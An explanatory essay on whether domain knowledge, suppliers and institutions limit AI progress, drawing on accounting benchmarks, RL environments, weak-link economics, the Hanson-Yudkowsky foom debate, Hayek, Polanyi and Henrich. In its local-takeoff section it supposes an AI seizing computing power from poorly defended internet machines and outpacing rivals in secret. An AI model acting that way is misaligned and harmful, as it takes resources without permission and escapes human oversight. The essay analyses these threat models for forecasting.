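# Do domain knowledge and specialised suppliers limit the speed of AI progress?

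## What the dispute is about

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what sets its speed. One side thinks domain knowledge and specialised suppliers limit it. Domain knowledge is whatever one must know to do well in a particular field, written down or not. Specialised suppliers are firms that make one kind of input, such as chips or training tasks, for many AI developers. On this view, AI improves in law, accounting or chemistry only as fast as somebody gathers the field's knowledge and suppliers provide the inputs. This side also expects gains in one field to spread slowly to others, because institutions and cultures hold much of the knowledge. The other side expects better learning algorithms, more computing power and AI systems that do AI research to get around these limits.

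### A model that can code meets a set of books

Current language models write and debug large programs. Bookkeeping is also done in software, so the skill might carry over. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested this for Mercor, a firm that sells expert-made data to AI developers. They simulated companies at the end of an accounting month, each with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Accountants wrote the tasks and planted errors for the model to catch.

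One of the simulated companies is a law firm. Law firms pay some costs on a client's behalf and recover them later, so these payments should be recorded as assets. This firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorney fees as an ordinary expense. The model, Muse-Spark-1.1, had to check whether such costs were recorded correctly. It read the ledger and wrote a script to search the accounts for misplaced bills. It reported a match because the account for client advances was at zero in both sets of records. But the account was at zero because the fees were missing from it. The model had never opened the addendum that specified how to treat them.

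Nothing suggests that the script was at fault. A bookkeeper with a few years' experience of law-firm accounts might have found that zero odd. Benchek and colleagues conclude that models need "accounting-specific training". That conclusion calls for some caution, because Mercor sells the material for such training and picked tasks on which three leading models had scored low. The example illustrates the problem but provides little evidence of how common it is.

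*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) offers an explanation for why skill at coding might not extend to business decisions. It describes an experiment in which coding agents using models from late 2025 worked in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which companies use to keep sales, stock, purchasing and staff records. One agent, told to buy only from American vendors, searched the vendors' names for words like "American" or "Northern", though the database had a field for the country, and its code ran. Software returns an error when a programmer misspells a field but usually not when a purchase breaks company policy, so the agent got plenty of correction on its code and almost none on its business decisions.

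The usual remedy is practice through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted towards what scored well. An RL environment is the simulated workplace or program where this happens, together with an automatic grader. *Anchor* (2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a test that shows what building such a simulation involves. Each of its 300 tasks runs in a separate copy of the business software Odoo, with a fresh database of customers, vendors and inventory. Developers can use the same kind of simulation for training, as Barber and Denain explain in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

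One side of the dispute expects models to need purpose-built practice for each kind of work. Somebody has to build a simulated law firm, then a hospital billing office, then a shipping agent, and each needs people who know the work. The other side sees this practice as a stopgap until models can learn a job the way a new employee does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes the purpose-built practice pointless, or they won't, and then human-level AI is not imminent.

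### Two questions about speed

Discussions of AI progress often fail to distinguish how fast the best systems improve from how fast improvement reaches further domains. Either can be fast while the other is slow. Suppose developers found no way to make models better at mathematics or programming for five years, while suppliers went on building practice tasks for one profession after another. The best systems would not improve in their best subjects, but AI would still become competent at new kinds of work every month. Alternatively, models might improve quickly in mathematics while their bookkeeping stayed poor.

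Transfer, meaning improvement in one domain from training in another, connects the two questions. If practice at code made models good at bookkeeping, nobody would need the simulated law firm, and gains at the frontier would carry over nearly everywhere.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and sectors, is another separate matter. When a law firm keeps its books without AI, the model may be unable to do the work, or it may be able to and the firm has not adopted it yet. Patel argued in the December 2025 essay that people blame slow adoption far too readily. Firms hire skilled newcomers all the time, he reasoned, so they would quickly adopt a model that really worked like one. This is a fair challenge, but settling it requires evidence about what models can do inside firms.

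The same person can predict rapid progress in answer to one question and be cautious about the other. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because such systems lack basic learning abilities. Eleven days earlier, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. These claims are compatible because the first is about what present models can do across the economy and the second is about how quickly their successors will arrive.

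### How strong is the claim?

"Domain knowledge limits AI progress" could mean that a shortage of domain knowledge slows progress, keeps it from accelerating, or stops it altogether. The table below uses invented numbers to show how these claims differ. A speed of 1 means as much progress per year as AI made in the starting year.

| Effect of the scarce input | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
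|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Slows progress | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | about 8 |
| Stops acceleration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Stops progress | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |

A slowdown can delay progress by less than it first appears. By the end of year 4, the slowed world has made only about half as much progress as the unhindered one, but the unhindered world passed that point early in year 4, so the shortage has caused a delay of less than a year. Where an input stops acceleration, AI still improves every year and may become extremely capable, but there is no runaway growth. Progress runs out only in the last row.

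The claims also need different evidence. To show that an input slows progress, one only has to show that more of it would help. To show that it stops acceleration, one also has to show that its supply cannot grow along with AI. Practice tasks could differ from electricity, for example, because if AI systems learn to write good practice tasks, every improvement in AI also increases the supply. To show that an input stops progress, one would have to rule out both further supply and any substitute, which is hard to do with evidence from the past.

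### When is an input a bottleneck?

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of it would speed up progress much more than adding more of any other input. One can test for a bottleneck by increasing one input while holding the others fixed and seeing how the speed of progress changes.

Suppose a firm teaches its model ten new bookkeeping procedures a month, using chips, engineers, and practice tasks supplied by accountants. Doubling either the chips or the engineers alone would raise the rate to 11. Doubling the practice tasks would raise it to 18, so the tasks are the bottleneck. If the firm then doubled the tasks again, the rate would reach only 19, because the chips couldn't process them all. The chips would now be the bottleneck, and hiring another accountant would make almost no difference.

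The firm could not have taught its model anything without chips, even at the start, but an input is not a bottleneck just because it is indispensable or expensive.

The test also assumes that the firm's methods stay the same, and this assumption is central to the dispute. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. A learner ten times as sample-efficient could learn the same procedures from a tenth of the tasks, and the firm's shortage would disappear without more accountants. So an input that is a bottleneck today can still be a poor guide to the speed of progress in three years.

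Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks "a key bottleneck". Their reasoning follows the test, since they argue that without diverse, high-quality tasks, a developer that uses more computing power on RL risks wasting much of it. They base the article on interviews with 18 people, including founders of firms that sell environments, who are well informed but also have a commercial interest. Nobody can double one input for the whole AI industry while holding everything else constant, so researchers have to work from prices, past episodes and small experiments.

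### How developers make a model, and where the experts come in

A developer starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Anthropic says it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so the most important suppliers at this stage are those that make and run the chips.

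Models learn domain knowledge in pretraining from text such as accounting standards, textbooks and accountants' arguments on web forums, without anyone having to prepare teaching material. Tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but cannot fully state, is harder to learn this way because it leaves fewer traces in writing. Patel tells of a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody will build a training programme for every small judgement in every laboratory.

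Developers also train models on expert demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model further on worked examples, such as a month-end close that an accountant has done correctly, and it learns to produce similar work. Successful attempts by another model can also serve as examples. Barber and Denain report that the method suits work where good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

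RL with graded tasks requires more from the expert. The model tries a task many times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat what worked in the better ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the algorithm has no differences to use and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. A task writer has to know both the field and the rough limits of what the current model can do.

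A task also needs a grader, which can check the answer in mathematics or run tests in programming. In accounting, someone has to specify what a good answer contains. For their benchmark, Benchek and colleagues had 42 accounting experts, with a median of eleven years' experience, write about 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task. The score leaves out anything those experts know but can't express as a criterion, and training on such criteria wouldn't teach it either.

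Companies other than the AI developers do much of this work. Firms like Mercor, Surge and Turing recruit experts and sell tasks, mostly for between $200 and $2,000 each, and a growing number of startups build the simulated software. Some software makers work with developers directly, as Benchling does with Anthropic on biology workflows. Developers also have their own teams, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been taking more of the work in-house. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this later part of training is highly labour-intensive, but synthetic data is making it less so.

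### Why automated AI research matters so much

AI researchers propose ideas, write code, run experiments and decide what the results mean. Automating AI research means having AI systems do these things with little or no human help. Anthropic watches for systems that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. One sign it looks for is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it can attribute to AI.

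Forecasters care about this question because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. If each round of this loop is quicker than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving AI software, without more chips. Patel (2026) hosted a debate between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which they disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is in the next few years.

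Local takeoff is the further claim that one project will rapidly outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself. This requires the leader to keep its discoveries from its rivals long enough to pull ahead. Patel doubted in December 2025 that a leader could do this, because competing developers had so far copied one another's advances quickly, perhaps through poached staff, rumour or reverse engineering. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion across several companies at once without a local takeoff.

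AI research is an unusual case in the dispute about domain knowledge because AI developers already employ experts in it. Barber and Denain give this as one reason to build environments in-house. Developers don't need to recruit outside experts to teach a model AI research, as they might for accounting. If automated researchers then discovered a much more sample-efficient way to learn, accountants might become unnecessary for teaching accounting too, because a model could pick up a firm's habits from its files and staff. In his forecast for 2030, Patel expects automated research to come first and expertise in every other field to follow soon after. Less than a year earlier, he had called that order "super implausible" because he doubted that a system without a child's learning abilities could work out the algorithm for them. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments,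 and whatever human researchers know about choosing good experiments but have never managed to write down.

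## The argument from tools, trade and suppliers

Automated researchers would still run on chips that somebody else made. The economist Robin Hanson based an argument on this kind of dependence in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts and some later ones. "Foom" was their word for a very fast local takeoff.

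Yudkowsky thought a single AI might make a large jump in capability within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a jump, some time in the next century, to world economic growth a hundred or even a thousand times faster. But he doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself, and he called this question of locality "the real sticking point".

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

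Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. A better lathe helps an instrument maker build a better gauge, and the gauge helps a machinist build a better lathe. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve very quickly, but these bursts usually run out. By Hanson's count, no more than three bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

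Hanson imagined a company called UberTool asking a venture capitalist for money. It has picked a set of tools that it thinks can improve one another unusually well. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

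Tools often improve one another, so the difficulty lies in UberTool's secrecy. Its toolmakers use steel, software and ideas from outside, which improve at the ordinary pace however clever the company is. Improving its own tools in private speeds up only the work done within the company.

Hanson also listed what affects the size of the leader's advantage when firms compete to build a product. The advantage grows if past wins help a firm to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if rivals can copy one another, or if firms buy inputs from each other, since some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Hanson noted that one early form of life seems to have eliminated all others, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information.

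Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought it explained much of why human brains took over the world.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson knew of one person who had come close to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. He then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in one demonstration. Their early understanding of a revolutionary technology did not give them a runaway lead. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made them radically productive, even at improving the tools.

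Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights before they are much use, and that these usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. He therefore didn't think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and doubted that travelling through time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Someone who saw today's accounting software in 1968 could have copied the menus, but the demonstration wouldn't have taught them how to record a law firm's payments on behalf of clients, or how to handle the other cases that customers had complained about over the years.

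Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have outpaced the rest of the world, but for a different reason. He argued that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the minds that made them. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into using the typewriter. The true gain would be 2 per cent, because the hard part of writing happens in the writer's brain, which the software doesn't improve. Yudkowsky compared such tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Run on its own code, the compiler might become 50 per cent faster, but it would be no better at optimising, so a second run would gain nothing.

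He also did some arithmetic on a firm that tries to pull ahead. If a 50 per cent gain in productivity leads to a further 10 per cent, and that leads to 1 per cent more, the total gain is about 67 per cent, which won't beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. And if the firm creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5 per cent improvement overall. Although he was Hanson's opponent, this is more or less Hanson's objection to UberTool.

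The Engelbart case is good evidence that a head start and clever tools are not enough, but much weaker evidence about AI. The team may have fallen short because it was too small a community, as Hanson argues, because its members' brains stayed the same, as Yudkowsky argues, or because the money ran out. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right. The difference matters because an AI that does the thinking would remove Yudkowsky's obstacle but not Hanson's.

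### Dreams of autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (1999) noticed that many visions of the future assume an unusual amount of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. The essay version, Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), offers a psychological explanation. For most of the past, people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Worldwide trade is recent, and Hanson thinks people haven't fully come to terms with how much they depend on it, so they picture future colonies, factories and machines as self-sufficient, like those tribes.

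Hanson illustrates the mistake with nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Enthusiasts imagined a factory the size of a refrigerator that could make any consumer product, including another factory. When Hanson wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of GDP, but its machinery and other physical capital accounted for only about 5 per cent. Control over atoms promises to directly cut the cost of only that 5 per cent. The factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and error recovery without people, which would require advanced AI.

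Hanson applied the same reasoning to the idea that one small group could take over the world through sudden technical advances. For this to happen, progress in the group's field would have to depend only on advances in that field, and the group would have to keep producing them at will. Hanson wrote that the world had "not yet seen a technology fitting this description". Designing smaller chips, for instance, keeps getting harder, but a richer world can spend more on it, so progress in chips depends on growth everywhere else. In the past, smaller, isolated regions grew more slowly.

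The psychology is the weakest part of the essay, because a belief can be correct even if people have bad reasons for finding it attractive. The economic argument is stronger. Hanson conceded that a high level of self-sufficiency is physically possible and said the question was whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. So the argument could fail if AI made self-sufficiency cheap enough.

One of the essay's forecasts now looks wrong. Hanson suspected that software would become much smarter than people collectively long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. A single language model now converses fluently, writes programs and reads ledgers. These models have the generality that Hanson doubted, but the firms that build them still depend on chipmakers and on companies like Mercor.

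In the mailing-list discussion, Yudkowsky's view was closer to Hanson's than it later became. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, guessed that a sudden takeover through nanotechnology would need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory. He thought a small laboratory could do it only if AI had already advanced to "semiautomated design".

When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, Yudkowsky answered that the value of automation depends on how much human labour is left in the process. Automating one step while people control many others brings only a marginal improvement, because the whole process can't run at full speed while it still depends on people. A closed, fully automated system would escape that limit, though he expected people to build such systems gradually. Hanson replied that a highly automated economy could still involve a lot of trade, with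 different groups automating different parts of production and shipping each other the results.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that a typical computer runs demanding tasks on its own general-purpose processor instead of sending them to distant specialised ones, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson thought it showed only that computing had adapted to current conditions, which could change in either direction. In the 1970s many people had expected everyone to share a few huge machines, but personal computers took over because sharing was a nuisance to administer.

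Developers now train AI models on huge clusters of specialised chips, and most users reach the models over the internet. This makes Yudkowsky's example much less useful as a guide to where the work gets done.

### Why nobody fears a super-city

In February 2010 Hanson added a comparison with cities. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson put real estate there at over 30 per cent of the total for developed countries, though the figures he quotes give closer to 27. The land is valuable mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Yet the city's layout dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

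Hanson imagines some very clever people discovering a deep theory of cities and using it to design a far better one. Each improvement attracts more residents, which makes the next improvement more valuable. The designers earn trillions, spend the money on a war machine and enslave everyone else. He says nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting many details right, and no single insight supplies them all. He thinks that minds, like cities, have parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, and that both improve best gradually.

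The comparison holds only if people have to improve minds the way they improve cities, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A developer can copy a program, change one part, test it and discard the failures within a day, which is impossible with a city. Pretraining also sets the fine details of a language model automatically. A model can therefore contain an enormous number of details without an enormous number of designers, although it still depends on text written by millions of people.

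Yudkowsky also thought that the parts of a mind depend on one another in complicated ways, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The brain has specialised parts that pass information to one another, so a single mind already contains something like an economy. He thought that expecting an AI to have humanlike ability in only one field was like expecting a world economy to be able to make toasters but not light bulbs. By that reasoning, an AI that could do biology research could also learn many other jobs, and a project that had one would depend less on outside specialists.

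### Why Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay local

Yudkowsky had to explain both why an AI would improve so fast and why its gains wouldn't spread. To explain the speed, he began with compound interest. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner can reinvest it at the same rate. The first kind of growth is y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. The second is dy/dt = m·y, where the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated.

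Throughout history, he argued, human brains stayed about the same while knowledge accumulated. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would also be improving its ability to make further improvements. He expected those improvements either to accelerate explosively or to peter out, as they had with Eurisko, a program that modified its own problem-solving rules and stalled after some progress. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He didn't believe anyone could use such equations to predict the course of a real AI.

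He expected the biggest jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to do the researchers' job. Extra hardware could also make a slowly improving system start improving rapidly. If the system rented 10,000 times as much computing power, or seized it from poorly defended machines on the internet, it might improve itself only ten times faster, but each discovery would then apply to all of that hardware.

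Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay local because AI systems with different designs could not easily trade what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program might store the idea of an apple in incompatible forms if they had learned about apples separately. A system could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a rival built on different principles.

His other reason was that a powerful enough AI could do its suppliers' work, which he called swallowing the supply chain. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and he couldn't improve either. Yudkowsky guessed that somebody who received a modern computer in 1950 couldn't have conquered the world with it, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A machine that could build copies of itself from raw materials, along with a library of designs, might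 have been enough. If the researchers were also software running 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of fifty minutes would be worth about a year of work.

Hanson didn't find the mathematics persuasive, because anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. Dozens of factors actually grow together, many of them in loops, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with a rare jump to a faster rate. He also tried to estimate how many great insights a runaway project would need. Twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was "nowhere near enough". The history of the field is the place to look for evidence on whether such insights exist or whether AI improves mainly by accumulating knowledge, as the long-running Cyc project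 assumed.

Some of Yudkowsky's assumptions look weaker now. He thought it unlikely that researchers with only a partial understanding would improve a system fairly smoothly while it already used huge amounts of hardware, and he said that such a path would count against him to some degree. Language models have developed much like this so far. Developers have also copied one another's advances quickly, as Patel observed, which counts against the claim that improvements stay with the developer who made them. But Yudkowsky's boldest prediction was about an AI that can do AI research by itself, and smooth progress before that point doesn't refute it.

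### The arithmetic of weak links

A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought the two sides disagreed about assumptions, not about which field's concepts to use. The commenter hoped for an economic model that both sides could accept while arguing about what numbers to put in it. The weak-link model, in which production requires many tasks and the slowest ones limit total output, comes close.

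Take a job with two steps that each last an hour. If a machine makes one step 100 times faster, that step takes 36 seconds, and the job takes an hour and 36 seconds instead of two hours. Output per day rises 1.98-fold. The same sum applies to a project in which the AI does half the work and suppliers provide the other half:

output = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

This is a harmonic mean with equal weights. Even if the AI's half became infinitely fast, output would only double. What matters most is how much of the work speeds up:

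| Share of the work made 100 times faster | Output (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 |
| 75% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

The harmonic mean is one case of a more general formula. Call the speeds of the tasks x₁, x₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Then

output = (w₁·x₁^r + w₂·x₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean has σ = 0.5. When half the tasks become 100 times faster, output rises 1.35-fold if σ is 0.3, 10-fold if σ is 1, and about 50-fold if the tasks are perfect substitutes. So the bleak result above comes from assuming that a project can't do much with a surplus of what AI does well.

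*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that σ is well below 1 for the United States economy, and uses 0.3 in its main calculations. It cites estimates of how easily machines can replace workers, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. In the paper's model, these estimates set an upper limit on σ. The paper also notes that the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. This is what one would expect if computing became abundant while other things remained scarce.

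Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP. If everything software now does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for all the thinking work that people do at computers, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, but would more than triple it with σ at 0.75. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

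These figures apply only if the slow tasks stay as they are. A firm that moved its spare people and money to those tasks would do somewhat better, and AI may also learn to do them. Jones and Tonetti allow for both in a second model, where automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. The outcome depends on how strongly gains lead to further gains, which they measure with a number called Φ. In a simplified version, the growth rate of a quantity X is proportional to X^(Φ−1). If Φ is 1, the growth rate is constant. If Φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as X gets larger, and in theory X becomes infinite at a definite date.

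When the model is fitted to American business as a whole, Φ is 0.95, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 5 per cent of the tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95 per cent multiplies output by between three and four when σ is 0.3, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve.

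The historical part of this argument relies on a shaky measurement. To measure automation since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. On those estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If automation was really half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The slow forecast for business as a whole uses the 3.6 figure, so it deserves less confidence than the basic arithmetic.

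Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups differ largely because economists take weak links to be serious constraints. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, disputes how long the constraints will last. Bayesian Investor expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, because he expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

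All these estimates describe a national economy. The inputs to AI research might be easier or harder to substitute for one another, so neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky can simply assume that σ is also 0.3 for AI research.

### When a project makes the slow input itself

A capable project might learn to make the slow input instead of waiting for a supplier, which would move it down the rows of the table. The early moves add little. Going from half the work to three quarters doubles the project's output from 1.98 to 3.9, while taking over the last 1 per cent doubles it from 50 to 100. Yudkowsky described a machine that could manufacture 99 per cent of itself but still needed "one last expensive computer chip". A project could be in that position for years and then pull ahead abruptly.

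Taking over a supplier's work sets a project back, though, because the supplier is usually good at it. In the example with equal halves, if the project replaced its suppliers with a home-made version that works half as fast, output would fall from 1.98 to about 1. The switch is worthwhile only if the home-made version catches up. It would never do so if it improved only at the suppliers' pace, but if it doubled in speed every year while the suppliers improved by 10 per cent, it would overtake them in a little over a year.

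Suppliers can use AI too. If a project sells its AI to chipmakers and to firms that write practice tasks, it will get better inputs, but so will those suppliers' other customers, which is how Hanson expected gains to spread. If the project withholds its AI, it keeps the advantage but has to learn to make chips and everything else it used to buy, while its rivals continue to trade with one another.

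Hanson's view of local takeoff holds only if a leading project keeps needing inputs that outsiders improve faster than it could alone, and if its own discoveries leak or are sold. His view doesn't require AI progress to be slow. The argument that weak links will slow the whole industry also requires AI to be unable to produce or replace the scarce input.

Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that can take over nearly all of the work of improving itself, including the research. Each improvement must lead to another at least as large, and the AI must get that far before rivals copy it, using hardware it already has or can quickly obtain. Some inputs would be much harder to take over than others. Practice tasks are mostly text and code, which AI already produces, so a project could plausibly stop needing firms like Mercor long before it could stop needing a chip factory.

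## The argument from culture and institutions

An AI project trying to replace a firm like Mercor would need what Mercor's accountants know, and some of that knowledge may be spread across the group rather than held by any one accountant. Writers from several fields think that cultures, professions and organisations hold much of what looks like individual intelligence. If they are right, an AI could be smarter than every living person and still have to wait for institutions to share their knowledge and change how they work.

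### Knowledge that no single person has

In the 1940s, economists were debating whether a central authority could plan an economy. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the planner could never gather the necessary information, because it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in many people's heads.

Hayek conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with more everyday knowledge, such as that a machine is standing idle or a warehouse has surplus stock. A shipper can earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Hayek also pointed out that people learn much of any job after their formal training ends. Statistics can't give a planner this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together goods that differ in place and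 quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

A language model is a little like Hayek's panel of experts. It can learn accounting standards from text, but its training data won't show that one client began paying late this month. Still, Hayek was arguing against a single planner and wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". A developer can run a copy of a model in every workplace, with access to the local files. Hayek also marvelled at how little the man on the spot needs to know about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it without knowing why. An AI system can respond to prices too. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one central model could know everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that many copies could learn what local people know.

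Hayek's shipper could presumably have told a colleague which steamers had room, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in tacit knowledge, which is harder to pass on. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out how cyclists keep their balance. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the rider's turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also described an imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had watched in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany.

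Polanyi later summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how. That example now supports the opposing view, because neural networks have learned to recognise faces from examples, without a programmer writing down the rule. But developers had an enormous supply of photographs to train them on, and nobody has a comparable record of the small adjustments that skilled bulb-blowers make.

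### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses lost explorers as a kind of natural experiment. If individual intelligence explained why humans can live almost anywhere, capable adults should be able to work out how to feed themselves in an unfamiliar place.

In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia. On the way back, they and a companion, John King, ran short of food at Cooper's Creek. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then learned to collect and grind nardoo themselves, but they grew steadily weaker even though they ate large amounts of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the harm, including grinding it with plenty of water, but the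 explorers had copied only part of the procedure. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party arrived.

One expedition can't prove much, since the men were already exhausted and illness may have had other causes. Henrich's example of manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is clearer. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough cyanide to poison people over years. A clever cook who tested each step would probably conclude that most of the work was pointless. That would be a reasonable conclusion from what she could observe, but if she skipped those steps, her family would eventually be poisoned. The Tukanoans avoid this by following the custom, without needing to know any chemistry.

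Henrich's cases are most convincing where mistakes take a long time to show. When they do, a tradition can contain answers that nobody in it could have worked out alone. His cases are a much less useful guide to fields where a learner finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked.

### Chollet and Hanson apply this to AI

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used this line of thought to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

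Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He argued that people with very high IQs don't gain power or solve great problems in proportion to their IQ, so their surroundings must limit them. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and a brain is one module in that larger system. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not design one smarter than itself, just as no individual human can. He also thought that growing knowledge slows researchers down, since each generation has to study for longer and work in a narrower field.

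Hanson reached a similar view by a different argument. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on human uniqueness attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. On that account, our ancestors became powerful because they began to accumulate what they learned. Hanson also thinks intelligence consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general, though he said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

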